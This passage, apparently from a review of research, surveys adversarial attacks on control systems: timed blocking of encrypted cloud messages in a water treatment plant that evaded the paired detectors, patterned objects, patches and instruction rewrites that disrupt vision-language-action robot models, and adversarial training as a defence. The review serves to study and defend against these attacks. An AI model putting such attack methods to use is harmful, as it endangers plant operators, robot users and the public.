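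Training against the attacks worked well. A controller trained against projected gradient descent had no violations under either attack. One trained against the fast gradient sign method had no violations under that attack, but 257 under projected gradient descent. Both earned slightly more than the ordinary controller when nobody attacked. Chung and Zhang describe projected gradient descent as the strongest attack of its kind, referring to its search within one time step. They did not test an attacker who plans from one hour to the next.

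Planning ahead might gain an attacker little here, because voltages depend on the current load and equipment settings, so a wrong inverter setting does no further harm once the controller corrects it. The batteries are the main exception. An attacker who tricked the controller into emptying them in the afternoon could leave no stored energy for the evening, when demand is often highest. The benefit of planning would therefore depend on how much the network relies on its batteries.

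### Plants that depend on the cloud

In *ICS-Sniper* (2023), Mitra, Liu and colleagues at the University of British Columbia showed that carefully timed interference can also work against conventional plants. They studied plants whose separate stages coordinate through a cloud server. The attacker controls a router between the plant and the server. The attacker can't read or alter the encrypted messages, but can see their size and timing and can block them. Neither the attacker nor the plant uses reinforcement learning.

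Most of these messages are routine, but a few are critical. Suppose one stage of a plant pumps water into a tank in the next stage. When the tank is full, its inlet valve closes, and the pump has to stop soon after or the pressure could burst the pipe. If the message about the valve doesn't arrive, the pump's controller keeps using the last information it received, much like the actuators in the wireless experiments.

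The attacker first watches a full production cycle for changes in the message pattern, which suggest that the plant is moving to a new stage. In a later cycle, the attacker blocks messages around the time of one of those changes. Blocking a single message would achieve little because the sender would resend it, so the attacker blocks the repeats too. The attack is therefore sequential, but the attacker plans only the timing. The attacker knows nothing about pumps or tanks and doesn't predict what the disruption will do.

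Mitra's group tested this on two versions of a six-stage water treatment plant. Both versions simulated the water and machinery, but one used simulated controllers and the other used real industrial ones.

| Controllers | Blocked for | Share of the cycle's messages lost | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 14 minutes, near the start | 4.7% | Clean water started about 15 minutes late |
| Simulated | 14 minutes, near the end | 4.1% | A valve stayed open for an extra 9 minutes 11 seconds |
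| Real | 1 minute, at the start | 2.5% | Clean water started 2 minutes late |

The attacker's first choice of moment was critical in 71% of cases, and its second choice was critical in the rest. All three attacks did modest harm, with delays about as long as the blocks or slightly longer. A comparison with equally long blocks at random moments would show how much of the effect comes from timing.

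The attacks were hard to recognise, but less so than the main result suggests. Mitra and colleagues count an attack as detected only if a detector that monitors the network and one that monitors the plant both raise an alarm, which never happened during an attack in any of their five scenarios. In three of the five, however, at least one detector raised an alarm during the attack. An operator who investigated every alarm from either detector would catch more attacks but would also have to deal with more false alarms.

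The researchers are now working on defences, according to *Cyber Threat Without Hacking into a System* (gHale, 2026). One is to pad messages and vary their timing so that critical ones don't stand out. Another is to give critical messages a second route. An owner can also keep the control loop inside the building. The hotel controller, for example, runs on a small computer on site, so an attacker on the internet couldn't cut it off from the valves.

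### Robots that follow instructions

Several papers from 2026 attack vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models learn mostly by imitating demonstrations, often with some reinforcement learning, so the results apply only partly to policies that learned by trial and error.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, designed a patterned ball that disrupts a robot when the ball is in the camera's view. The attacker places the ball once and does nothing more. They tested it in simulation and on real robots against two models, Pi0 and RDT. On average, it reduced the robots' task completion rate by 31.2% to 39.9%, and in complex scenes the rate fell almost to zero.

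As with the roadside poster, attacks that are equally simple to carry out can take different amounts of planning to design. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a printed patch that pushes the robot towards the same chosen action whenever the camera sees it. The designer tries the patch on many separate scenes but doesn't have to consider where the robot's movements will lead. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes an attack that changes the robot's instruction once, and the designer chooses the new wording based on where the robot ends up.

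*SABER* (2026) also alters only the instruction, and rewards its attacker for the outcome of the whole run. The attacker's goal can be to make the robot fail, take unnecessarily long or break a safety rule. The paper calls the attack a sequential decision problem, but the sequence consists of the steps in creating the attack, not repeated interference while the robot moves.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) found that, in simulation, a robot under an earlier patch attack typically corrected brief deviations and carried on. A patch that only disturbs individual movements may therefore do less harm than its effect on each movement suggests.

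### Tests on physical equipment

Few of the attack results involve physical equipment. The table includes two earlier examples, the wheeled robot that left its track and the magnetic tags in *PhantomTac*.

| Study | Physical equipment | Attack | Learned controller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Robots and a patterned ball | Object left in view | Yes |
| Fan and colleagues | Small wheeled robot | One-step, on camera data | Yes |
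| *PhantomTac* | Robot arm and humanoid robot | Object left in place | No, fixed force limits |
| Mitra and colleagues | Industrial controllers, with a simulated plant | Planned blocking | No |

None of these experiments compares a planned attack with a one-step attack on the same physical machine. The wireless experiments would be a good place to start such a comparison, because pendulums and small drones are cheap and a padded cage makes crashes harmless. A physical test would also show whether a plan learned in simulation still works on a machine with friction, delays and slightly different weights.
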